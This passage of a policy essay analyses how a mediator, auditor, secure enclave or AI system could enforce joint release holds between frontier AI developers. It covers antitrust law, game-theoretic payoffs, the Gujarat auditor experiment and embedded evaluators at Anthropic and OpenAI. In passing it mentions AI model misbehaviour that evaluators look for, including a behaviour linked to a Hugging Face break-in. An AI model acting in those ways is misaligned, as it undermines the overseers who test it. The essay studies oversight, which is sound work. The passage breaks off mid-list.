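The other existing model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. It might already cover some research on AI risks, but Felstead would prefer an explicit exemption. Even that would let developers tell each other about a danger, but not agree to hold back because of it.

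### Guidance or an exemption?

Until December 2024, federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors described "safety zones" for agreements unlikely to do harm. The Justice Department and the FTC then withdrew the guidelines as outdated. Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman of the FTC, dissented. By June 2026 the two agencies had opened a joint inquiry into new guidance, and Felstead reports that they received several requests to protect joint safety work by AI companies.

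In June 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives went further and submitted an amendment that would have given companies an antitrust exemption for work on certain AI security risks. It provided for companies to notify the Attorney General and the FTC of a "delay or limitation" and to describe the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. That wording seems to go beyond sharing information and might cover some joint holds. The exemption would have been an affirmative defence, which a company can raise only after being sued, so the threat of litigation would have remained.

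In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which concerns sharing information about risks from frontier models. A Google executive said the bill would give the industry clear rules for sharing threat intelligence and working on standards (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Gold (2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill.

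Amodei's September essay turned the argument towards a slowdown. A week later, FTC chair Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect them from competitors. Critics outside the administration agreed, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

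The companies' public arguments can't settle what their motives are, because a group of market leaders would gain from slower competition whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Altman's view that OpenAI needed no exemption to begin supports the critics on audits and evaluators, since neither requires rivals to restrict output together. It does not answer Amodei's point about agreed limits on progress, where the legal risk is real. The terms companies would accept are better evidence of their motives. A developer worried about safety could agree to keep prices and customers out of the discussions, give the exemption an expiry date, and let outsiders choose the tests. Those terms would appeal much less to a would-be cartel.

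Antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One recalled a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevented agencies from weighing safety against lost competition, and feared that doing so would lead them to weigh many other social goals too. Several favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department comments on a specific proposal before companies carry it out. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and quoted only a handful of them, so their answers are better evidence of the arguments than of what antitrust experts generally think.

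A letter of this kind would suit joint testing, where the main obstacle is uncertainty. It would do less for a mediator that holds back releases, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Felstead thinks a statute that required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would largely remove the problem, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Duball reports that Trump was still opposing federal legislation in the autumn and that Congress was at an impasse. If Congress passed such a law, developers would no longer need a mediator to make them stop, but someone would still have to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

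## What must the mediator be trusted to do?

Even if competition law allowed AI developers to appoint a private mediator, they would have to believe that it would carry out its plan. The theory assumes that it would, without giving them a reason to believe so. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz define a mediator as a "reliable authority", and in *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023), players believe that the mediator "never deviates from its protocol". Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, point out that economists usually make the same assumption about auctioneers, even though they design auctions assuming that bidders will cheat whenever they would gain from it.

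### Seven duties

A mediator must follow its published plan. Once a developer has signed, it can no longer protect itself, so if the mediator holds its model and lets the rival release, the developer gets 0. Akbarpour and Li show how hard this kind of cheating can be to notice. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If the winner bids $100 and the auctioneer charges $99, the winner can't tell whether someone else bid $99 or the auctioneer made it up. Akbarpour and Li call such cheating safe for the auctioneer, because everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. If a mediator let one client launch a model in breach of the plan, everyone would see the launch. But it might get away with misreporting a test score to keep a client waiting.

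The mediator has to know who has committed, because the plan depends on it. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz imagine an informed mediator located at a router that every player's message must pass through. AI releases don't pass through such a router, and developers might interfere with each other's messages to the mediator. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, warn that a player could disrupt the network so that the mediator never receives the others' commitments. Suppose B had locked its model away and A blocked B's message. The mediator would treat A as its only client and release A's model, and A would get 6. To prevent this, the mediator could make every commitment binding only after publicly confirming that it had received them all.

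When someone stays out, the mediator must withhold cooperation, even if this hurts a client. In experiments by Ivanov and colleagues, a mediator that only maximised its clients' welfare let outsiders free-ride, although they describe a mediator as "benevolent". Human mediators can also be too soft. In the bargaining experiment by Casella and colleagues, the best plan was to walk out on half the pairs in which both sides claimed to be strong, but human mediators walked out on only 35%. In the version where strong players were rarer, the best plan was to walk out on all such pairs, but they walked out on only 50%, although walking out guaranteed them a payoff of 40 in both versions.

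If a hold lasts until a model passes joint tests, the mediator must also judge the results correctly. If it wrongly passes a rival's model, the client waits while the rival sells, just as if the mediator had betrayed it. Even an honest mediator can make this mistake, because developers can hide models or submit weaker ones. Sun and colleagues point out that any commitment, even one nobody can break, may rely on false information, and that users often have reason to misreport.

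Under the original plan, the mediator needs to know only who has signed, but a mediator that judges models will learn much more and must keep it secret. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that this is difficult because nobody can credibly promise not to exploit information after seeing it, and confidentiality agreements require costly monitoring and litigation. The mediator could misuse a secret even without passing it to a rival. On blockchains, the parties that order transactions can see other people's pending trades and insert their own just before or after them. Similarly, a mediator that knew a release was about to be delayed could trade in the company's shares.

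A mediator must be impartial both in writing the plan and in applying it. In an earlier example, a plan that left one developer with 5.5 and the other with 1 was still an equilibrium. Sun and colleagues review an experiment in which one learning program learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gain from cooperation. They also warn that a mediator can take bribes without risk if no single player can prove that it cheated. In the running example, B would pay up to 2 to release alone, because it would get 6 instead of 4. A would lose 4, so it would have reason to offer more than B, but only if it knew about the bribe. The clients could catch some of this cheating by sharing information, but they would have to show each other what they had asked the mediator to keep secret.

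Lastly, the mediator must refuse to change the plan after developers have signed, even if its clients ask. Two developers would never both want the same change, because no outcome gives both of them more than 4. With ten, nine might ask for an exception if the tenth refused to sign. If everyone expects the mediator to agree, its threat won't deter anyone from refusing. Casella and colleagues give an example of how peace can become less likely without this commitment, using the version of their game with fewer strong players. A mediator bound to its program can in theory secure peace 77.8% of the time. If the mediator instead decides after hearing the reports, they describe an equilibrium in which weak players are honest only two-thirds of the time and peace falls to 69%. A plan could still allow for improvements, such as better tests, if it stated in advance when they could take effect.

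### How much failure can joint commitment survive?

Several of these failures have the same result. A mediator that mistakes who has signed, goes soft on an outsider or grants a late exception may hold a client's model while the rival is free to release. Let *w* be the probability that it does this when only one developer has signed. If B releases without signing, A gets 1 by releasing too, but by committing it gets only

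(1 − *w*) × 1 + *w* × 0 = 1 − *w*.

Committing is therefore no longer weakly dominant, however small *w* is.

Joint commitment remains an equilibrium with much larger errors. If B has signed and A releases instead of signing, A gets 6 when the mediator wrongly holds B's model and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 1 + 5*w*. By signing, A gets 4. It therefore gains nothing by staying out as long as

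*w* ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 3/5.

Signing's dominance is fragile because it depends on a tie. When B stays out and releases, a perfect mediator gets A the same payoff A would get on its own, so the slightest flaw makes signing worse. But when B signs, signing is worth 3 more to A than releasing, so A would prefer to leave only if the mediator's errors wiped out that whole margin.

A small flaw still matters to a developer that doubts its rival will sign. If B will either sign or release, A should sign only if it thinks B will sign with probability at least *w*/(3 − 4*w*). The table gives this threshold for several error rates. The last column assumes that being left behind would ruin the company, so S is −50 instead of 0.

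| Chance that the mediator wrongly holds a lone client's model | Confidence needed that the rival will sign, S = 0 | Confidence needed, S = −50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 15% |
| 10% | 4% | 67% |
| 30% | 17% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 98% |
| 60% | 100% | 100% |

With the original payoffs, A can tolerate a fairly unreliable mediator. But if being left behind would be ruinous, A must be fairly sure of B before it signs, even if the mediator's error rate is only 10%.

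A mediator could also betray a client after both have signed. Suppose that with probability *e* it secretly lets B release while holding A's model. A then expects 4(1 − *e*), which is at least as good as the 1 it would get from joint release as long as

*e* ≤ (R − P)/(R − S) = 3/4.

Committing even stays weakly dominant up to that point, because this betrayal happens only when both have signed, and signing then has a margin of 3. But if S is −50, the limit falls to 3/54, or about 5.6%, so A would have to be more than 94% sure that the mediator was honest.

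Betrayal is a bigger risk for A if the mediator is biased against it. If the mediator is equally likely to betray either client, A sometimes gains from the cheating. With the original payoffs, A then expects 4 − *e*, where *e* is now the total probability of a betrayal, so signing is always better than joint release. With S at −50, A expects 4 − 26*e*, and signing is better only if *e* is below about 11.5%, roughly double the limit when A is the only victim.

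The opposite error, releasing both models after both developers have signed, does the clients less harm. Each developer then gets 1, the same as without a mediator, and committing remains weakly dominant unless the mediator makes this error every time. A mediator that is unsure who has signed would therefore protect its clients best by releasing, but this would expose the public to untested models.

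The risk of a leak, like the legal fees in an earlier example, lowers a developer's payoff from signing whether or not its rival signs. If signing brings a 5% chance of a leak that would lower A's payoff by 10, A should sign only if it thinks B is more than 17% likely to sign.

### Replacing the mediator with messages

Since the early 1980s, cryptographers have looked for ways to do without a trusted third party. Secure multiparty computation lets a group calculate a result from everyone's private information while revealing nothing else about it. Game theorists have also asked whether players can get the benefit of a mediator just by talking to each other.

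Gerardi gives a simple example of how this can work, which fits the three cards in the game of chicken: "both hold", "only A releases" and "only B releases". A needs to learn its own instruction without learning the card, and there is no mediator to draw one. Two other players can do it between them:

1. The first player secretly makes up a rule that replaces each card with another, or with itself. The second player secretly picks a card. The card that counts is the one the rule gives for that pick, so neither player knows which it is.
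2. The first player scrambles the rule with a second random rule and gives the second player only the combined version.
3. The second player applies the combined rule to its card and sends A the result, which is just a label.
4. The first player sends A a list of which labels mean "hold" and which mean "release".

A now knows its instruction but not the card. Either helper could lie, so in Gerardi's full scheme three players send each message and the receiver believes the majority. He proved that, under some technical conditions, five or more players can achieve everything that an advising mediator could.

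The number of players such schemes need depends on how many might cheat. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2008) allows for up to *k* players who cheat together when they gain from it and up to *t* more who might do anything, perhaps out of malice. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) extends the analysis to networks where messages can take any length of time to arrive. The table shows the total number of players, *n*, that each method needs.

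| What the players can use | Condition | Players needed for *k* = 1, *t* = 0 | Players needed for *k* = 1, *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages | *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | 4 | 7 |
| Private messages, known payoffs and a way to punish cheats | *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | 3 | 6 |
| Public announcements (approximate result) | *n* > 2*k* + 2*t* | 3 | 5 |
| Cryptography (approximate result) | *n* > *k* + 3*t* | 2 | 5 |
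| Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure (approximate result) | *n* > *k* + *t* | 2 | 3 |
| Private messages that may arrive late | *n* > 4*k* + 4*t* | 5 | 9 |

In the approximate versions, a player may still gain a little by cheating. A public-key infrastructure is a system for verifying which cryptographic key belongs to whom. Six developers using only private messages could withstand one self-interested cheat but not two working together. These conditions are sufficient for every game, though some games need fewer players. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* shows that the results for self-interested players also hold under a stricter standard that rules out empty threats, so four players are enough where Gerardi needed five.

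Late messages make cheating easier because nobody can tell a player who is refusing to answer from one whose message is delayed. Geffner (2021) proves in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* that the condition in the last row cannot be weakened in general. A way to punish cheats reduces the number of players needed, but one method requires each player to leave instructions with an executor who carries out the punishment if the talks stall, so the players would still have to trust someone to act for them.

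These schemes remove the need to trust a mediator, but Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that players may have to trust the public-key infrastructure instead. They think people may find this easier.

A more basic limit is that all these schemes replace a mediator that only advises. After the messages end, each developer still makes its own choice. In the running example, the only advice both developers would follow is to release, so even a perfect cryptographic replacement would produce the same useless advice.

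### Private advice to many players

The mediator in *Robust Mediators in Large Games* also only advises, but it handles secrets differently. It serves many players with private information, such as drivers who use a navigation app. If the mediator simply collected everyone's information, calculated an equilibrium and told each player what to do, one player could lead it to a completely different equilibrium by opting out or lying, and might gain from the change.

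The solution is to calculate the advice so that each player's report has at most a small effect on the probabilities of the advice the others receive. This property, called joint differential privacy, protects players' secrets and removes most of the gain from lying or opting out. Using the mediator and following its advice is then nearly the best choice for each player, and any gain from doing otherwise shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. The mediator must generally be able to verify what its users tell it about themselves, except in congestion games, where a player's payoff depends on how many others choose the same option.

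This approach suits drivers much better than AI developers. It requires many players who each have little effect on the others, but there are only a few leading developers, and one release can reduce a rival's payoff from 4 to 0. The privacy guarantee would also remove the threat that makes an acting mediator work. A signs because its refusal would change what the mediator does with B's model. Suppose the guarantee meant that A's refusal could raise the probability of the mediator releasing B's model only from zero to 10%. A would then expect (0.9 × 6) + (0.1 × 1) = 5.5 from releasing, compared with 4 from signing. To deter A, the mediator must release B's model at least 40% of the time after a refusal, so A's decision must have a large and visible effect on B.

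### Running the plan in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is hardware that runs a program in isolation and can prove to outsiders which program it ran. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how this works on current Intel processors and Nvidia AI chips. The hardware detects tampering and encrypts the program's memory with keys that the host computer's operating system never has. It also signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. An outsider can trace the signature to the manufacturer and check the software before trusting it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that this proves nobody has modified the program, even though the outsider can't inspect the machine.

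An enclave could run the mediator's plan. Before signing, the developers would read the program, agree on it and check that the enclave was running that version. This addresses Gerardi's objection that players would need an impartial person to program even a machine mediator, because each player would write the program to favour itself. A developer that could understand the program would not need to trust whoever wrote it. The operator could not treat an outsider more leniently than the program required, or change the rules to favour a client that had bribed it.

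Enclaves can also make it safer to share secrets. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) considers an inventor who can't sell an idea without revealing it to a buyer, who then has no need to pay. In the proposed scheme, each side sends a program into an enclave to examine the idea and bargain over it. If the programs agree, the enclave releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the inventor. If they don't, it deletes everything. Two developers could use a similar arrangement to find out whether their models were close enough in capability for a joint hold to make sense, without learning the details of each other's models if they failed to agree.

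This protection holds only for secrets below a certain value, because the companies that provide the enclaves might break into them. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers, so that a group of *k* would have to collude to steal it. If each breach has a probability *p* of detection and a provider that is caught pays a penalty *C*, the secret is safe up to a value of

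*k* × *C* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] / (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose the penalty is $100 million and the probability of detection is 50%. One provider can then safely hold a secret worth up to $100 million. If three providers would have to collude, the limit rises to $2.1 billion. With a 10% chance of detection, the limits fall to about $11 million for one provider and $112 million for three. The files of a leading AI model could easily be worth more than either.

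Enclaves could also help judge compliance. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and Marino, 2025) proposes a scheme in which an auditor and a developer load the model, the test program and the test data into an enclave. The enclave runs the tests, and the developer and auditor publish the results with a proof of how the enclave produced them. Users can later check that they are using the model that passed, which would make it harder for a developer to test one version and sell another.

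The hardware is not yet ready for all of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that enclaves on AI chips need more research and development before governments can rely on them to check what the chips are doing. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says that the strength of the proof depends on the particular enclave, an up-to-date list of approved software and trust in the manufacturer. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that people with physical access to a machine have defeated the protections of all three main chipmakers. A mediator's enclave would therefore have to be kept where neither the developers nor the mediator's own staff could reach it alone.

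Cryptographic proofs can show that a program ran correctly without relying on a chipmaker, but they are slow. In 2023, Sun and colleagues estimated that such proofs made a neural network the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 10 to 20 times slower to run. Cryptography can more easily bind a mediator to hidden rules. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) shows how the designer of a set of rules can commit to them and prove that they have certain properties without revealing anything else about them. A mediator might use the same approach to fix its tests in advance, so that developers could neither train for them nor accuse it of changing them later. The cryptography would not stop the mediator from breaking its rules, but everyone would know if it did and could punish it.

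### Facts and power

These methods can protect advice and secrets and prove that a program followed its rules, but they can't establish whether the developers gave it true information. An enclave can show that a model scored 92% on a test, but not that the model is the developer's best, that the test measures danger well or that another training run isn't under way elsewhere. A mediator would still need inspectors, chip counts or informants to find out.

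These methods also don't give the mediator power over a release. An enclave controls only what must pass through it, such as a decryption key or a permission that chips need before they will start. If the developer has a usable copy of the model on its own servers, it can ignore the program's order to hold the release. The mediator could penalize the developer for this, but Sun and colleagues argue that monitoring and penalties are not enough when cheating can occasionally bring an enormous reward. They cite exploits of this kind that caused $20 million in losses. A developer that expected a decisive lead in AI would have far more to gain.

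The table shows what happens in the running example when the mediator fails in each duty, and what might reduce the need to trust it.

| Duty | Effect of failure | Possible substitute for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the published plan | A betrayed client gets 0; signing stops being worthwhile if betrayal is more than 75% likely, or 5.6% if S is −50 | An agreed program in an enclave, for actions the program controls |
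| Know who has committed | Any chance of holding a lone client's model ends dominance; joint commitment survives up to 60% | A public record of signed commitments that bind only once the mediator has confirmed them all |
| Withhold cooperation when someone stays out | The same limits apply, and outsiders free-ride | An automatic rule that leaves the mediator no discretion |
| Judge compliance correctly | A rival releases while the client waits, and the public may face an unsafe model | Tests in an enclave, for models that developers submit; nothing comparable for hidden ones |
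| Keep secrets | Signing has a cost even if the rival stays out, so it is no longer dominant | Enclaves from several providers, for secrets below a certain value |
| Favour nobody | One client takes most of the gain or pays for a secret advantage | A program that every client can check, though they must still agree on a fair plan |
| Refuse later changes | Threats lose their force, and developers wait for exceptions | A program that nobody can alter before an agreed date |

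## Could an outside auditor be the mediator?

Secure hardware can prove that a program followed its rules, but someone still has to inspect the developers and judge their models. Auditors do similar work in other industries, examining a company's confidential records and telling outsiders whether its claims are true. Their experience suits them to two of the mediator's duties, judging compliance and keeping secrets. But they lack the power to act. An auditor that finds A breaking an agreement to hold can report it, but can't stop A's release or release B's model in response.

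### From reporting to acting

An auditor would have more influence if it could publish its findings, trigger penalties or hold a key without which a model can't launch.

| Added power | Effect in the running example | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a breach | B responds sooner, so A gets 6 for less time | The developer delays or censors the report |
| Triggering a penalty | Holding is A's best choice once the expected penalty exceeds 2 | No court enforces the penalty, or A can't pay it |
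| Holding a release key | A can't launch while the auditor withholds the key | A has a usable copy that needs no key |

Only quick publication deters a breach. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, assessed Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. Suppose B learned of A's breach after the same delay and responded at once. A gains by releasing first if it has the market to itself for more than 60% of the period that matters, so publication would deter A only if that period lasted at least 27 weeks. An auditor could report a simple breach much faster than it could review a company's risks, if it didn't need the company's approval.

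A penalty has to be larger when the auditor misses more breaches. It must exceed 2.5 if the auditor catches 80% of breaches, and 5 if it catches 40%. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* models a third party that audits developers' spending plans, then either subsidises the developers that will reach a safety threshold or penalises those that won't. Both approaches can produce more safety for the money than subsidies for safety research alone. The subsidy has to depend on how safe a developer will be after receiving it, because one that looked safe beforehand might become less careful once it had the money.

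An auditor could act as the mediator if it held a release key, such as a digital signature that cloud providers or chips require before they will run a model for customers. If both developers signed up, the auditor would withhold its signature until their models passed the joint tests. But if only B signed up, the plan would require the auditor to approve B's untested model at once. An auditor whose business depends on catching unsafe models might refuse, and A could then stay out and release alone. It would be safer for the auditor only to certify whether a model has passed, and for a separate keyholder to apply the plan.

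### What happened when polluters lost control of their auditors

Even an auditor that only issues certificates may be tempted to please the company that hired it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a way to remove that temptation in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

From 1996, Gujarat required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. But plants chose and paid their own auditors, so a reputation for leniency attracted business. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees, less than it usually cost to take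 and analyse the samples. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, selected at random, moved to a new system for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
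- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad firms with better ones. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others.

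The changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. Without rechecks, a plant could bribe its auditor for a good report. Auditors who weren't randomly assigned would profit from a reputation for leniency, even with rechecks.

The result matters even for AI evaluators that refuse money, because an evaluator that wants a developer to invite it back has much the same reason to be lenient as a Gujarati auditor that wanted to be rehired. A common body could remove that reason by assigning evaluators to developers and rotating them.

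Rechecking would be harder to copy in AI audits. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the sulphur dioxide again, but nobody can measure the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. Rechecks and bonuses for accuracy would have to apply to narrower claims, such as whether a company's monitoring covered every training run.

Honest audits also needed a regulator with the power to punish polluters, and might have changed little without one. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and it reserved the harshest penalties for plants far above the pollution limit. Those plants reduced their pollution the most.

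### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so tests just before release couldn't have caught it. Some of the worst risks also come from models that a company still uses only internally. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but a mediator would also need early access to find a hidden model.

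In September 2026, Amodei promised embedded evaluators, who he wanted to assess how Anthropic trained its models as well as the finished models. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees received company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Japanese-language report by Akinai Kanehiro (2026). The table compares this arrangement with METR's earlier testing of one Anthropic model, which METR (2026) described in September, and with a study that Apollo agreed to carry out at OpenAI in November.

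| | METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR inside Anthropic | Apollo inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The model for ten business days, plus test scores and answers from Anthropic | Similar to staff, excluding customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model architecture | Selected models, training data, records and researchers, for four months |
| Publication | Anthropic could edit the summary | No veto, but Anthropic can remove material in set categories and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can request removal of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
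| Power over a release | None | None | None |

METR can say publicly what access it received and whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Each company chose its own evaluators. METR relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies, although it uses a lot of free access to their models. Anthropic's standard for independence says evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Akinai reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluation work, because the pooled or government funding Anthropic would prefer does not exist. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)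 says Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In October it published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. The review was written under older terms that would have let Anthropic block or censor it, but Anthropic did neither. METR agreed that the risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour had been low in July, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. In November it reviewed another part of the report and found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. These reviews are good evidence that METR will publish criticism. But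 neither could delay a release, and a developer would press METR much harder over a verdict that might cost it months of sales.

OpenAI's programme also includes METR, Goodfire and Transluce. METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but says this limited access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

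### Audit standards and government institutes

So far each developer has negotiated its own terms with its evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes common standards for auditors who would examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Some of its authors work for organisations that might do the auditing, including METR, Apollo and Transluce.

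They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, gives auditors more confidential information so that they rely less on what the company tells them. Only the fourth would allow an auditor to rule out significant deception by the company, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. A mediator would ideally work at the fourth level, since a client can cheat by hiding a model, but a lower level could be enough if each client put down a large enough deposit.

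Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors' independence by requiring them to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They would also standardise audit terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and create an "auditor of auditors" with power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of US public companies. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that this power would need to be backed by regular rechecks. The regulator there could already strike off dishonest auditors, but 29% of audits still contained false readings.

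Audit findings would go out of date when the audited systems changed, so an agreement to hold back training could not rely on audits done only at launches. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is closer to what such an agreement would need, because METR assessed companies instead of individual models and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals.

Government institutes have one advantage, which is that developers don't fund them. But the UK set up its AI Security Institute as a research body, not a regulator that could hold back a model. The European Commission, which includes the European AI Office, has more power. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model, ask the developer to withdraw it from the European market and fine a developer that refuses. But it enforces the law against each company separately and has no plan for holding back A's model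 because B is holding back its own. Public bodies also depend on the same small group of experts. METR advises the European AI Office under contract, and the UK institute is one of METR's donors.

### Is an invited evaluator a real check?

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify people with such close ties, and that free access to models is a payment in kind, since the companies sell that access. METR says it discloses any conflicts it can't remove, and it refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies. Disclosure lets readers allow for a conflict, but it doesn't make the evaluator impartial.

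The evidence from Gujarat is a better reply. Audit firms there reported far more honestly under different incentives, although psychological research cited by Duflo and colleagues suggests that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. Random assignment also weakened the audit firms' ties to particular plants, so this evidence supports assigning evaluators to AI companies more than it supports letting the companies choose them.

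Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A law like the one Amodei outlined in November could prevent that. Without a law, the mediator's plan could treat expelling an auditor as withdrawing from the agreement. If A expelled its auditor during a joint hold, the keyholder would release B's model, leaving A with at most 1 instead of 4. A developer with something to hide would then gain nothing by expelling its auditor, provided the keyholder acted before that developer could release its own model.

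The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix quickly. Placing six people in each of five developers would take 30 people, and METR lists only 27 technical staff besides its leadership. The work is also slow. When the biosecurity group SecureBio reviewed the biological and chemical sections of an earlier Anthropic risk report, it received 110 pages of extra material and asked the company more than 70 further questions over two months. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting specialists and automating routine checks. A mediator also wouldn't need a full risk assessment, since it only has to know whether each client has kept the agreement and passed the tests.

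More auditors would make it harder to keep testing consistent. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has warned that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, EconoTimes reports. She also noted that the software around a model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. If A's auditor tested the bare model while B's tested the model with its tools, B might have to wait because of a capability that A's model also had. The developers would have to agree on the testing methods in the plan before they signed.

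A single auditor for all developers would make comparison easier, but it would hold several rivals' secrets. To keep such secrets separate, METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename and lets only the researchers evaluating that model generate or see its output (METR, 2026). Anthropic's agreement also separates the embedded team from the rest of METR. Even so, METR (2026) reported two security incidents that it considered near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an auditor with every leading developer's secrets would attract more capable attackers.

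Separate audit teams could limit the damage by sending the keyholder only a pass-or-fail verdict, but that would make it harder to check whether the teams were equally strict. In Gujarat, the same engineers could recheck many plants because one plant's pollution readings were of little use to another. But an inspector who rechecked several AI developers would learn the secrets the separate teams were protecting.

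## Could an AI system be the mediator?

An AI system might solve one problem with human auditors, who cannot compare rival developers' models without learning secrets the developers want to keep from each other. It could read every developer's records and apply the same standard to all of them, and its operator could then reset it so that it kept nothing. Whether developers should trust it depends on which of three jobs it does.

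| Job | Example | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the plan | A program releases B's model if only B has signed | The program runs as published |
| Find terms or judge compliance | A language model reads confidential records and decides whether B's model has passed | The verdict is correct and impartial |
| Act for the developers | Each company's AI agent proposes plans and decides whether to sign | The agents understand the plan and serve their companies' interests |

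Carrying out the plan takes almost no intelligence. A few lines of code in a secure enclave would follow the two-developer plan more predictably than a language model, which might interpret it differently from case to case. Machine learning can help find a good plan, as it did in the public goods games, but developers can then write that plan as an ordinary program.

### AI agents that propose plans and sign them

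In the experiments behind *CoopEval*, language models were the players. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. These six played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and two other games:

- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the seller who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less, so each wants to undercut.
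- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

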